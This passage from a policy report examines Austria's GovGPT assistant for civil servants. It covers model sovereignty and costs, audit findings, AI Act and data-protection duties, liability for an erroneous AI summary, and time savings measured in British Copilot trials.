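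Even with open weights, Austria could not inspect the training texts or check whether the developer had the right to use them. Krenn and colleagues advise checking the weights, licence, training data and training code separately, and point out that only whoever trains a model fully controls its data.

Austria is most dependent on others for chips. The BRZ does not appear to have published which ones it uses, but the study's recommendations for larger systems rely on graphics processors from Nvidia, an American company. Much of the software in these examples also depends on Nvidia's programming platform. Even a European language model needs an American supplier if it runs on Nvidia chips. Losing that supplier would have a slower effect than losing a cloud service, which a provider can cut off within a day. The BRZ could keep using the chips it already owns, but it would have trouble replacing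 them or expanding.

Austria also does not control future versions of the model, because Mistral decides what to develop next and on what terms to offer it. An older copy keeps working, but it lacks information about laws passed after its training unless someone supplies the text. FFG's *SecuredGPT Ergebnisbericht* explains that the project's developers therefore considered a publisher's reputation and record of regular updates when they chose a model. "Sovereign" fairly describes how Austria runs GovGPT and stores its data. For the model and the chips, the word mostly means that the state hopes to have a choice between suppliers.

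### Replacing the model

Pröll promised that the government could change suppliers, and the study's design follows the same principle by allowing the model to change while the platform around it stays. If GovGPT is built like this, the BRZ could connect a new model to the existing service without changing the interface, and officials might not notice the switch at first.

The new model has to fit on the available chips. According to Krenn and colleagues, a model at ordinary precision needs about 2 gigabytes of graphics memory per billion parameters, so one with 7 billion parameters needs 14 gigabytes and one with 70 billion about 140. The BRZ can shrink a model by storing each number less precisely, which brings the 70-billion model down to about 40 gigabytes, usually with a small loss of quality. It also has to keep 20 to 30 percent extra memory free for users' open conversations.

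Testing a new model probably takes longer than the technical change. The new model may summarise better but follow a ministry's letter format less reliably, and standing instructions that worked with the old model may need rewriting. The BRZ would have to run both models on the same documents and compare the results. If it also replaced the small model that turns passages into vectors, it would have to process every knowledge library again, because vectors from two different models are not comparable.

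### The exception for cloud services

The March cabinet paper from the Bundeskanzleramt also allows the administration to use AI applications in the cloud, outside the BRZ, for data not subject to a legal or contractual duty of secrecy. The paper calls for clear security and compliance rules but does not spell them out or require a European provider. In November 2025, the Chancellery's Denner (2025) had already sketched a shared platform in *Künstliche Intelligenz in der österreichischen Verwaltung*. It could use open or proprietary models, on the state's own hardware or in a private cloud.

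The exception seems to have no effect on GovGPT yet, because the Chancellery promised in July that requests and uploads would be processed on the BRZ's infrastructure. Other Public AI applications could use the exception, and a later version of GovGPT might too. The promise to keep data from third parties is weaker than the promise about where data is processed. It would not necessarily rule out using a cloud company, because data protection law does not count a company that works on the state's instructions as a third party.

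If GovGPT used a cloud model, it would need a way to sort requests. A question about a published law could go to the cloud, but a personnel file would have to stay at the BRZ. Many requests mix public and confidential material, for example when an official pastes two sentences from a confidential draft under a public report. Krenn and colleagues describe a system in which one program estimates how much personal information a request contains before another assigns it to a model. That would help, but the cabinet's criterion is secrecy, and a confidential negotiating position might contain no personal information.

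The exception would give officials access to stronger models for harmless tasks, but it would weaken the simplest argument for GovGPT, that officials do not have to think about where their text goes.

### The study on a federal language model

The cabinet paper calls the BRZ's service a "federal language model" (Bundessprachmodell), although the service runs models that others trained. The study by Krenn and colleagues, which the innovation ministry financed, examined whether Austria should have its own model and covers developments up to April 2026. According to FFG, the project was supposed to give decision-makers a legally sound and ethical basis for a federal model. Specialists in AI, law, ethics and environmental assessment surveyed the ministries and compared three options.

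The first option is to use an existing model and supply it with documents, as GovGPT does. The second is to adapt an existing model with further training. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the computing this requires by leaving the model's original numbers unchanged and training a small addition to them. For example, if one part of a model is a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, or almost 17 million, LoRA can add the product of two narrow tables, one of 4,096 by 8 and one of 8 by 4,096. Only these two tables change during training, and together they have about 65,500 numbers, or 0.4 percent of the original. The third option is to train a new model from the beginning.

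| | Use an existing model | Adapt a model | Train a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 6 to 18 weeks for a pilot, 6 to 12 months for a central platform | 12 to 18 months | At least 24 months |
| Cost | 40,000 to 150,000 euros for the first hardware | 100,000 to 400,000 euros with LoRA | 14 to 30 million euros or more |
| Control over training data | None | Only over the added data | Full |

The three costs cover different things. The first is for hardware and excludes staff and running costs, while the other two are for developing a model with 13 billion parameters. The hardware range also looks like the price of a small installation and would hardly pay for a service used by 180,000 people.

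The figures for new models are easier to check, because other countries have built such models. The Swiss model Apertus cost 27 million francs, and the Dutch GPT-NL has a budget of 13.5 million euros. About a quarter to a third of this money went into the main training run. Most of the rest presumably pays for people, data and preparation, so cheaper chips alone would not make a national model cheap. The owner also has to keep training the model, or its knowledge becomes outdated.

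Krenn and colleagues' main legal finding makes adaptation less attractive than its price suggests. Further training with personal data is a new purpose under data protection law, and they found no statute that permits it where the state acts with official authority, for instance when it issues a tax assessment. They call this a real limit for now. It would matter less for a model trained on published laws. Document retrieval needs a legal basis too, but they consider it generally feasible. Copyright also limits what officials may put into a library. Official texts are free to use, but a newspaper article may need a licence.

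Under the EU's AI Act, a public body that builds a licensed model into its own system counts as a provider as well as a user, which brings additional duties. If it adapts the model heavily, it can also become responsible for the model itself.

The study recommends four phases. The administration should first build a secure common platform, then extend it to handle many different models and applications. Only after that should it adapt models for needs that existing ones cannot meet. The last phase is training models, and the study favours small ones for special purposes, such as a technical language that hardly appears in ordinary training data. According to the study, the first phase has already begun with GovGPT and the BRZ's model service.

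This advice suits the government, which had already chosen that path, and the authors consulted the BRZ, among other organisations. The reasoning is still convincing. Training an Austrian model would have taken at least two years and many millions of euros, and officials would still have needed an interface, a search function and staff to run it all. The case for training a model is stronger if Austria cares most about knowing what is in the training data, since neither of the other options provides that.

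The study also advises against relying on one model for everything. It calls for retesting whenever models or data change, and for cooperation between the administration, companies and research institutes. GovGPT follows the first recommendation only if the BRZ offers several models, but so far Pröll has named one supplier.

### The price of control

The study also gives some idea of where the money for a service like GovGPT goes. Running a model locally requires people to look after the chips, the search function, security and quality, as well as specialists from the ministries to check the content. A hypothetical team of ten, at 100,000 euros each, would cost a million euros a year, far more than the hardware for a small installation.

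Buying hardware often pays for itself within 12 to 24 months, according to Krenn and colleagues, while the cloud is cheaper for prototypes and small teams. The savings depend largely on how heavily the chips are used. If officials use GovGPT for ten hours a day, five days a week, the chips are in use for 50 of the week's 168 hours. The BRZ also pays for the other 118 hours, when the hardware sits idle unless it has other work to run. This is a good reason to share the service with provinces and other applications, although they would need it at much the same times.

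Electricity is probably a smaller cost. The study uses published figures of about 1.6 kilowatt-hours per 1,000 chat requests for a medium-sized model and 17.3 for a large one. If 180,000 employees each sent five requests a day, the medium model would use about 1,400 kilowatt-hours a day and the large one 15,600. At an assumed 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is 280 or 3,100 euros a day. These figures are rough and were not measured at the BRZ, but the difference between the models is large enough to matter. Agents use several times as much energy as a simple chat because they call the model repeatedly for one task.

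### How far the models trail the best

More control can also mean lower quality. The most capable models are generally closed, and in late 2026 the best open-weight models are still some months behind them. How far behind GovGPT is depends on which Mistral model it uses. A small model that fits on one chip would be much further behind than Mistral's largest.

The preference for European models may widen the gap. Krenn and colleagues expect freely available Chinese models, such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, to become more relevant for local use. The BRZ could technically run such a model without sending data to China, just as it need not send data to Mistral. But the model would retain any political restrictions its developer had trained into it. The cabinet paper permits additional models where needed, so the choice of a European one is partly political.

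A gap of some months probably matters little for much everyday work. When the Chancellery collected ideas for AI from the administration in 2025, 37 of 60 submissions concerned text processing, Denner reports. Turning notes into a paragraph or shortening a clear report does not require the best model. The official supplies the facts and can judge the result fairly quickly.

Research on making models smaller also suggests that a weaker model loses least on simple tasks. In the results that Krenn and colleagues collected, small models kept 95 to 99 percent of a larger model's performance when they sorted texts into categories, but only 75 to 95 percent when they wrote complex texts. Krenn and colleagues present these as rough values that vary with the method, and the figures do not measure the gap between Mistral and its competitors.

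The gap matters more when the official asks which of three exceptions in a law applies to a case, or wants a summary of a long file whose documents contradict each other. Models that work through intermediate steps before answering can help with such questions but take much longer and use far more computing power. The study therefore advises using them only where a task needs them. If the document search misses the decisive passage, even a stronger model will usually give a wrong answer, though a better-written one. Trials have measured some of these errors in similar assistants, but not in GovGPT.

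Officials will also compare GovGPT with the chatbots they use at home. If it is clearly worse, some will go back to pasting drafts into public chatbots. The BRZ could gauge this risk with a blind test in which officials rate answers from GovGPT and a leading closed model to the same hundred harmless tasks. The cabinet's cloud exception seems to allow such a test.

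## What auditors, researchers and the law require

Running GovGPT at the BRZ keeps drafts away from foreign companies, but it does not determine what officials may do with the answers. *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Bundesverwaltung* (2025), a report to parliament by the Court of Audit (Rechnungshof), is the fullest independent account of how ministries have handled that question.

### The Court of Audit's review

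The auditors worked from March to June 2024 and looked mainly at 2021 to 2023. They examined the BRZ and four ministries: the Chancellery, the finance ministry, the climate ministry and the ministry then responsible for the public service. GovGPT did not exist yet, so the audit describes the habits that ministries later brought to it.

The ministries had no common definition of AI, and each decided for itself which systems to report. The auditors gave them a template for describing these systems. The audit excluded standard software with AI functions, such as Microsoft Office. The auditors did not test any system technically, so a ministry could have done well in the audit even if its tool gave wrong answers.

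The four ministries reported 35 AI applications and projects to the Rechnungshof, 26 of them at the finance ministry. Of the 35, 13 were in use, eight were in development and 14 were feasibility tests. One of the Chancellery's tests dealt with training material for the SAP personnel software and was probably the forerunner of KI-SUN.

The ministries condensed the 35 systems into 20 descriptions. Fourteen of these gave the risk as minimal, but only one came with a written risk classification. Five mentioned a development model designed for AI, which covers steps such as testing, monitoring and updates. None mentioned an AI-specific standard or certificate. Many of the systems may well have been harmless. One, for example, just picks the best scan of a photograph. But without a written classification, nobody outside the ministry can check the reasoning behind a risk rating.

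Of the audited bodies, only the finance ministry had a binding rule on outside AI tools, which from January 2024 banned staff from using them for internal or classified information. The Chancellery, which now leads Public AI, had neither a binding rule nor compulsory training. No audited body required staff to label text produced with AI.

The finance ministry was also the only one with staff trained specifically for AI, including data scientists who work on tax and customs fraud. The other ministries relied mostly on workshops and voluntary courses. About 50 people attended the public service ministry's online workshops on AI in 2023.

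None of the four ministries had a separate AI budget, and two could not tell the Rechnungshof what their AI cost. The finance ministry gave a total of 31.5 million euros for 2021 to 2023, but this covered whole IT projects that contained some AI. The climate ministry gave no figure for its two applications. The auditors also criticised a contract in which the digitalisation department, then part of the finance ministry, hired the BRZ to survey AI in the administration. The department paid the full price of about 69,500 euros in April 2023, before the BRZ had done most of the work, which weakened the department's bargaining position. The sum is small, but the BRZ is now the main supplier for Public AI.

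### How the audited bodies replied

The Chancellery promised to consider guidelines and compulsory training, and pointed out that some of the standards the auditors wanted were still being developed. It also argued that it often could hardly separate AI costs from other project costs. The Rechnungshof answered that the Chancellery had separated them for some of its own projects.

The climate ministry disagreed more openly and considered special AI rules redundant because its internet rules already applied. The auditors insisted on specific rules, and GovGPT strengthens their case. Internet rules can stop officials from uploading confidential files to public websites, but they don't help officials decide how carefully to check a summary from the administration's own system.

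The finance ministry welcomed many of the recommendations but often made its support depend on available resources. The BRZ replied that it had started work on an AI strategy and was testing an AI assistant along with rules for its use. The public service ministry did not reply.

### The recommendations and GovGPT

The Rechnungshof made 33 recommendations. The table compares those most relevant to an assistant for officials with what the government has published about GovGPT and Public AI.

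| Recommendation | What is public | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate AI across ministries | A shared programme, a shared model service and a task force | Met |
| Develop common solutions with the provinces | Talks about GovGPT in July 2026 | Partly met |
| Expand training | A booklet, help with writing requests, and courses | Met |
| Make awareness training compulsory | The Chancellery offered courses but did not call them compulsory | Not visibly met |
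| Set measurable goals, costs and milestones | Start dates and access targets, but no costs | Partly met |
| Commit the cabinet to the ethics guide | No such decision appears to be public | Not visibly met |
| Use AI-specific risk classifications and standards | Nothing published for GovGPT | Not visibly met |
| Adopt binding staff rules, including on labelling | Staff must check results, but no full set of rules is public | Unknown |
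| Record AI costs separately | No price and no finished payment model | Unknown |
| Keep an overview of AI in the ministries | The Chancellery began an "AI map" in December 2024 | Unknown |
| Pay suppliers only for work they have delivered | No public contract with the BRZ | Unknown |

Public AI also helps meet the recommendations to set strategic goals, cooperate actively in joint committees and put the national AI strategy into practice. Outsiders can hardly judge whether the advice has been followed on recruitment, organising AI work inside a ministry, preparing for the EU's AI Act or using the BRZ's own good practices. Other recommendations, such as those on data strategies or handing over documents when a task moves between ministries, have little to do with GovGPT.

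The government has done best on coordination, the lack of which was one of the auditors' main complaints, and worst on publishing documents that would let others check its work. Some of these documents may exist internally. A risk classification for GovGPT might be only a few pages long, and the government could publish it without revealing anything sensitive about the system.

### The ethics guidelines

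In 2023 the public service ministry published a guide to AI and ethics, *Digitale Verwaltung und Ethik* ("Digital administration and ethics"), which the AIT Austrian Institute of Technology wrote for about 95,000 euros. According to the Rechnungshof, the guide contains questions on eight criteria: legality, transparency, fairness, efficiency, security, accessibility, accountability and digital sovereignty. The ministry published short guidelines for staff in June 2024 and a second version of the guide, with more on law, in December 2024.

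The guide is voluntary because the public service ministry could not impose it on the other ministries. The auditors therefore wanted the cabinet to adopt it and each ministry to commit to the principles of trustworthy AI. Only eight of the 20 system descriptions reflected the guide's first version, but some of the systems were older than the guide.

Since April 2025 the Chancellery has been responsible for the public service and for coordinating AI. The guide and GovGPT now belong to the same department, which should make it easier to turn the guide into rules for GovGPT's users. For example, a rule on accountability could require an official to note in the file when an AI summary contributed to a decision.

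### The study for parliament

The Institute of Technology Assessment at the Austrian Academy of Sciences studied digital administration on behalf of parliament between October 2025 and June 2026. Allhutter and colleagues combined a literature review with nine interviews, an online survey, a workshop with experts mostly from the federal administration, and another in parliament. They received 29 complete survey replies from 24 public bodies, including 12 of 14 federal ministries, five provincial bodies and six of Austria's roughly 2,000 municipalities. The survey therefore covers the ministries well but provides little evidence about municipalities.

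Almost all of the bodies used generative AI in some form. In the expert workshop, participants named "shadow AI", the use by staff of AI services their employer has not provided, as an important reason to build their own tools. The fear behind GovGPT, that officials paste drafts into public chatbots, is therefore common among the people who run the administration's IT. The workshop did not measure how often this happens.

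Allhutter and colleagues found that some bodies had no clear goal for their AI, so they could hardly tell whether it was a success. In many cases, either nobody evaluated the system while it was being introduced, or the contractor who built it did, despite having an obvious interest in a good result. The same problem would arise if the BRZ alone judged GovGPT. A university or the Court of Audit could test it with the BRZ's help, as long as the BRZ didn't choose the questions or decide which results to publish.

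The researchers also warn that officials may lose skills they no longer practise or come to depend on the tool for their thinking. They add that responsibility can become unclear when several people handle a text and each assumes that someone else has checked it. For the housing report, the official might trust GovGPT's summary, her head of department might trust her, and nobody would open the table with the costs.

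In their study, Allhutter and colleagues are more hopeful about narrow tasks than about general chatbots. They consider the benefit obvious when AI sorts travel receipts and people only check the unclear ones. A general chatbot has no fixed task, which makes its benefit harder to measure. By this reasoning, the planned tool for travel expenses may be easier to justify than GovGPT.

To reduce dependence on AI companies, the researchers favour models that a public body runs itself. These offer some protection if a company fails or limits its service. Anthropic, for instance, temporarily restricted access at busy times in spring 2026 because it could not meet demand. All the projects the researchers came across seemed to use open-weight models. This makes it more likely that GovGPT does too, though the study does not say which model GovGPT uses.

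But Allhutter and colleagues do not think open weights make a state independent. Large companies do most of the training, which shapes a model's cultural and political leanings. Even the Swiss model Apertus, whose developers aimed for unusual openness, was trained partly on text written by other companies' models. It therefore picked up some of those models' behaviour, and the doubts about the copyright of their training data also apply to it.

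The study advises parliament and the administration to support open-source software, cooperate across levels of government and involve employees early. It also recommends ongoing evaluation and democratic control of AI, and purchasing rules that set standards before a public body buys a system. GovGPT fits the advice on cooperation and local models. To follow the advice on evaluation, the government would have to publish more than access figures.

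### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act applies directly in Austria and sets duties according to risk. The parts that matter most for GovGPT are the rules on staff competence, labelling and high-risk uses.

Since February 2025, Article 4 of the EU AI Act has required organisations that provide or use AI to take measures so that their staff understand it well enough for their work. The law prescribes no particular course or exam. A booklet may be enough for someone who shortens invitations, but a caseworker who summarises medical files needs to know what errors such summaries can contain. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this duty with a requirement that member states and the Commission encourage such training. This would change little for GovGPT, because the state is also its users' employer.

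Article 50 requires that people know when they are talking to an AI system, which matters for the citizens' chatbot ida. Providers must also mark AI-generated text in a form that machines can detect, unless the system only helps with standard editing or barely changes the user's text. Under a May 2026 deal between the European Parliament and the member states, providers of systems already on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule. The Chancellery has not said publicly how GovGPT marks its output.

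A separate duty requires a visible label on AI-generated text that an organisation publishes to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A ministry could therefore draft a press release with GovGPT, have an official edit and approve it, and publish it without a label. The duty doesn't cover a letter to a single applicant, because the letter isn't published. The Court of Audit went further and recommended binding rules on labelling AI content throughout official work.

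### When casework becomes high-risk

Whether GovGPT counts as high-risk under the AI Act depends on what its provider intends it for and what a ministry uses it for. Being a general office assistant does not by itself make it high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. It also covers certain uses in policing, migration, education, employment and the courts.

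This list very probably covers asking GovGPT whether a particular applicant meets the conditions for housing assistance, if the ministry intends officials to use it that way. It does not cover asking for a summary of a study on housing benefits. Summarising the applicant's file is a borderline case. Article 6 exempts systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only do a narrow procedural task or prepare an assessment that a person then makes. The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, meaning that they automatically evaluate personal characteristics.

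The wording of a request can determine whether the task is narrow. "List the documents in this file with their dates" is narrow, but "Summarise the evidence that the applicant is unable to work" requires the model to select what counts as evidence, and an official with 30 files on her desk may adopt the result. A ministry that wants to stay below the threshold should therefore state which requests it permits in casework. The AI functions in the ELAK need such a rule even more than GovGPT, because they work directly on case files.

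According to the Rechnungshof, the duties that come with high-risk status include risk management, technical documentation, human oversight and an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. A ministry that turns GovGPT into a tool for assessing applicants could also become responsible for the provider's share of these duties.

The auditors' timetable gives August 2026 as the start date for the duties on such uses, but the May 2026 deal moved it to 2 December 2027. Ministries therefore have about a year left to decide where GovGPT may help with a case. Waiting would be risky, because habits that officials form in 2026 will be hard to change later and other laws already apply in full.

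Austria still had no national authority to supervise these rules in June 2026. The duties exist without one, but they are harder to enforce.

### Personal data and secrecy

EU data protection law applies to a prompt just as it does to an email or a file. If an official types an applicant's name and illness into GovGPT, the ministry is processing personal data and needs a legal basis, usually the law that tasks it with deciding the application. Health data need a stricter justification. Keeping everything at the BRZ avoids some of the risks of using outside suppliers but does not remove these requirements.

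The law also limits how much personal data an official may enter. GovGPT can improve a paragraph in a letter without the applicant's name, date of birth or diagnosis, so the official should leave them out, but it needs the diagnosis to summarise a medical report. Knowledge libraries raise a further problem because they make it easy to combine files that the ministry collected for different purposes. A library with 200 applications could help an official find similar cases, but it could also reveal things about a person that have nothing to do with their current case.

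People can ask a ministry which data it holds about them and have wrong data corrected. These rights can cover a GovGPT chat that mentions them, if the chat still exists. A false summary of someone's file is inaccurate personal data, even if the file is correct. Austria's data protection authority cannot fine public bodies, but it can order them to change or stop their data processing. People can also claim damages.

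Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a bank relies heavily on it. GovGPT only drafts and summarises, but an applicant could argue that its output also counts if an official signs whatever it suggests. The comparison is imperfect because a summary, unlike a credit score, is not usually a direct judgement about a person. It would be strongest if the summary ended with a recommendation.

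On 1 September 2025, shortly before GovGPT's launch, Austria abolished its constitutional rule of official secrecy and introduced a general right to information. Officials must still keep information secret where a protected interest requires it, such as public security, undisturbed decision-making or another person's privacy. The authority must weigh these interests in each case.

GovGPT lowers the risk of a leak to an outside company, but officials can still share too much with each other. An official who is allowed to read a disciplinary file is not allowed to put it in a library that her whole department can search. The change also complicates the cabinet's exception for cloud services, which covers only data without a legal or contractual duty of secrecy. If secrecy depends on weighing interests case by case, officials cannot always tell within seconds whether the exception covers a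 request.

### Chats as official records

The Freedom of Information Act (Informationsfreiheitsgesetz) covers any existing and available record that serves official purposes, whatever its form. A chat in which an official works on a draft law seems to fit this definition. An authority could object that the chat is like a personal note or an unfinished draft, or that releasing it would interfere with preparing a decision. No leading court ruling on chats with an AI assistant appears to exist yet, so officials are safest assuming that someone may later read what they typed.

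The government has not published how long the BRZ stores chats. An authority generally has four weeks to answer an information request and can extend this by another four. If the BRZ deleted chats after a week, most requests would come too late. If it kept them for years, journalists could request them, but so could lawyers in a dispute, and a security breach would expose more of them.

The right to information could also fill some gaps in what is known about GovGPT. Anyone can ask for test results, the risk classification or the rules for staff. Authorities must also publish information of general interest without being asked, unless a reason for secrecy applies. In principle, this includes contracts worth at least 100,000 euros, and an agreement between the Chancellery and the BRZ could well reach that sum.

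A GovGPT chat does not enter the ELAK just because the BRZ stores it. Documents in the ELAK count as the originals, as Allhutter and colleagues explain, and the case file has to show how an authority reached its decision. If a chat only improved the wording of a letter, the final letter is enough, but a summary that supplied a fact on which the decision rests should be in the file.

### Could managers use the logs to monitor staff?

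Logs can technically show when an official starts work, how many documents she summarises and which questions she needs help with. A manager might want to know why one official sends 50 requests a day and another none.

Usage data about an identifiable employee are personal data, so the ministry may not collect them for security and then freely reuse them to rate performance. Austria's civil service law allows checks on individual officials' computer use mainly to protect the systems or to investigate suspected serious misconduct. Staff representatives also have rights when a ministry introduces technology that can monitor employees. Using AI to evaluate performance from the logs would be another high-risk use under the AI Act.

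These limits still allow usage statistics that name nobody. In a team of three, such figures may identify people anyway, so the BRZ should set a minimum group size. The Chancellery does not appear to have publicly promised not to use chats for performance reviews. Such a promise would also help, because officials who feel watched may go back to tools on their private phones.

### A wrong summary in a decision

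Suppose a federal authority pays a benefit, invented for this example, to people who reduce their working hours to care for a sick relative. The law requires a reduction of at least three months. An applicant submits a 45-page file with two letters from his employer. According to the first, he will work part-time in March and April. The second, 20 pages later, extends this to the end of June.

The official asks GovGPT for a summary. The summary reports a reduction of two months and leaves out the second letter. She rejects the application without checking the file.

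The authority is responsible for this decision. Under the March cabinet paper, each ministry remains responsible for what it decides with AI, and general administrative law has the same effect. The official who approved the rejection is answerable to her employer. The applicant does not have to find out whether Mistral's model, the BRZ's software or the wording of the request caused the mistake.

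He can contest the decision as he could any other. Under general procedure, which special laws can change, he has four weeks to complain to an administrative court. The authority can correct its mistake first. If it doesn't, the court can examine the facts again and usually decide the case itself. His best argument is that the file contains a letter proving four months. He doesn't need to prove that the official used AI, because the finding is wrong either way.

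He may also have a procedural argument, because an authority must normally let a party comment on the results of its inquiry before it decides. If the official had written to him that she was assuming a two-month reduction, he would probably have pointed to the second letter. This old rule is a good safeguard against AI errors, since the applicant often knows the facts best. It works less well for people who don't understand official letters or are too ill to answer them.

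If the delay costs him money, for instance because he has to take out a loan, he can claim damages from the state for an unlawful and negligent decision. He must first have tried to prevent the loss by contesting the decision. He cannot sue the official directly, but the state can recover money from her if she acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

Her instructions would partly determine whether skipping the check was grossly negligent. If a written rule told her to compare every decisive fact with the original document, her defence would be weak. But if the ministry had only told her to check AI results in general, gave her 30 cases a day and praised GovGPT for saving time, the ministry would bear much of the blame. The binding rules that the Rechnungshof called for would therefore protect careful officials as well as applicants.

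EU product liability rules would probably not help an applicant whose benefit arrives late, because the loss is purely financial. A new directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, explicitly covers software, but it deals with harm such as injury, damaged property or lost data.

To find out later what went wrong, the authority would need the official's request, the summary, the version of the model, the list of documents GovGPT received and the passages the software passed to the model. Asking the same question again may not reproduce the summary, because the model can answer differently each time and the BRZ may have replaced it since. The file should also show who checked the summary and against which documents.

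Without this record, the applicant could still win, because both letters are in the file. The authority would correct one decision but would not learn whether the official had uploaded only half the file or GovGPT had missed the second letter. If GovGPT often misses later corrections in long files, other applicants may have lost their benefit in the same way, and some of them will not have complained.

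Saving every chat in the ELAK would fill the files with trivial text and store more personal data than necessary. A better rule would be to save only chats that supply a fact or a legal argument for a decision. In this case, the official would save the summary and add a note such as "Length of reduction checked against employer's letters", which she could truthfully write only after opening both letters.

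## What trials of AI assistants found about time saved and errors

GovGPT is supposed to save time, but checking every decisive fact against the file takes time. At the launch, Pröll justified the tool by saying that 44 percent of public employees will retire within thirteen years and that the government will refill only every second post. Kurier linked the plan to leave posts unfilled to budget cuts. Whether an assistant can make up for the missing people depends on how many posts disappear and how much time the tool saves. No measurement of GovGPT's time savings appears to be public, so the best evidence comes from trials of similar tools, above all Microsoft's Copilot in British government offices.

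### How many posts Austria plans to cut

Pröll's two numbers describe different groups. The 44 percent refers to public employees in general. Deckenbacher (2026), a member of parliament for the ÖVP, used the same share in a July speech about some 365,000 people, including teachers and people who care for the sick. For federal staff alone, Bundeskanzleramt's *The Austrian Federal Civil Service* puts the share of the current workforce expected to retire by 2037 at about 42 percent.

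The refilling rule covers far fewer people. It comes from a cabinet decision of 12 December 2025. Grüner (2026), another ÖVP member, told parliament in February that it applies to administrative posts vacated through retirement and runs until 2030. He called it a political commitment that requires no change in the law, so a later government could presumably end or extend it without one. The government hopes to save 540 million euros by 2030 and put 108 million of that into digitalisation, according to The International's *Austria Plans €540 Million Savings in Public Administration by 2030*. It is not public whether GovGPT gets any of this money.

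The December decision also set yearly targets, and in June 2026 the cabinet fixed them for each ministry. Chancellor Stocker's *Aufnahmepolitik 2026-2031* (2026) lists cuts to the general administrative service of 1.5 percent by the end of 2027, 2.0 percent by the end of 2028 and 2.5 percent by the end of 2029. These add up to 6 percent, the total Deckenbacher gave. The targets roughly fit the refilling rule. If 44 percent of staff retire evenly over thirteen years, about 3.4 percent leave each year, and leaving half of those posts empty shrinks the workforce by 1.7 percent a year.

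Most federal posts are exempt from the cuts the government wants to make in 2028. *Personalplan 2028* (Stocker, 2026) excludes the interior, justice and education ministries, the courts, teaching staff and the military service. The 439 posts to be cut are 1.5 percent of the rest, so about 29,300 posts are not exempt. That is a fifth of the 146,032 posts that the finance ministry counts for 2027 in *Personal des Bundes* (BMF, 2026).

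The ministry expects a net reduction of 1,848 posts between 2027 and 2031, which is about 6 percent of the administrative service but only 1.3 percent of all federal posts. In December the government had spoken of roughly 2,600 full-time positions. The numbers may differ because the December plan exempted professions such as the police, while the June plan exempts whole ministries, including their office staff.

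### What British officials reported

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. It drafts and summarises texts and can search the documents its user has permission to read. Several British public bodies tested it from autumn 2024.

In the largest trial, which ran for three months, 12 organisations gave 20,000 employees a Copilot licence, according to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). Towards the end, 7,115 people answered a survey in which they estimated how much time Copilot saved them on an average day, choosing from ranges that went from less than five minutes to more than an hour. The analysts counted each answer as the middle of its range, except for the highest range, which they counted as 60 minutes. This gave the trial's best-known result, an average saving of 26 minutes a day, or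 13 working days a year.

Someone who reports saving half an hour has to imagine how long the work would have taken without the assistant, so the estimate depends on imagination as well as memory. About 36 percent of licence holders answered the survey, and people who like a tool are probably more willing to fill in a survey about it. The true average could therefore well be some way below 26 minutes. It would be about nine minutes if everyone who didn't answer had saved nothing, but that is too pessimistic, since around 80 percent of licence holders used Copilot at least once a month.

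Savings varied widely around the average. Of those who answered, 17 percent noticed no clear saving, while more than a third saved over half an hour. Drafting documents saved the most time, 24 minutes. Scheduling and similar tasks saved about nine, though people did them more often. The professions that were least satisfied also saved the least time. Policy teams, for instance, had trouble when their sources contained several conflicting opinions. This is a bad sign for a ministry, where much of the work is weighing such opinions.

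The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) looks more closely at individual tasks. The department gave about 70 percent of its 1,000 licences to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. In November 2024 it asked them to keep a diary for a week. For each task, they recorded how long it took with Copilot, estimated how long it would have taken without it, and noted whether they used the result and whether they would have done the task at all without the tool. The 300 usable diaries covered 1,424 tasks.

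The last two questions changed the results considerably. The evaluators counted the time spent on a task as lost if the official would not have done it without Copilot, or if nobody used the result. Suppose an official spends 20 minutes making an illustration with Copilot and thinks it would have taken her two hours by hand. If she would have made it anyway, she has saved an hour and 40 minutes. If not, she has lost 20 minutes.

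| Task | Hours saved per task, first estimate | Hours saved after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 0 | −0.6 |

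The correction is rather strict, because an extra task can be useful. An official who summarises a study she would otherwise have left unread hasn't necessarily wasted her time. Still, the corrected figures are better for planning staff numbers, since extra tasks don't reduce the existing workload.

The corrected averages also allow a rough comparison with the larger trial. Multiplying them by the number of tasks of each kind gives about 610 hours saved for the week. That is two hours per diary, or 24 minutes per working day, close to the 26 minutes from the cross-government survey. But both results rest on people's own estimates, and volunteers kept 82 percent of the diaries, which makes the agreement less reassuring. Microsoft's usage data suggest more modest use, with about 30 percent of licence holders using Copilot on a normal working day and the average user taking 72 actions with it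 in three months.

The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the saved time made people more productive, though it had collected little data on this. Six colleagues without a licence said they had not noticed any improvement in the Copilot users they worked with. Some users spent the saved time on more strategic work. Others attended training or took a walk at lunchtime, which may benefit them but does not cover the work of colleagues who have retired.

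A third evaluation, the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), added a large comparison group. It covers 3,549 licences in the department's central offices from October 2024 to March 2025, and compares survey answers from 1,716 users with those of 2,535 colleagues who had no licence. The analysts used regression to estimate Copilot's effect while holding constant age, job, grade and similar characteristics, as well as how keen people were on AI.

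The estimated saving was 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. The largest savings were 26 minutes for searching for information and 25 for writing emails. Both are above the daily average, so the figures for single tasks cannot be added up. On a seven-point scale, users rated their job satisfaction 0.56 points higher than non-users did, and the quality of their work 0.49 points higher.

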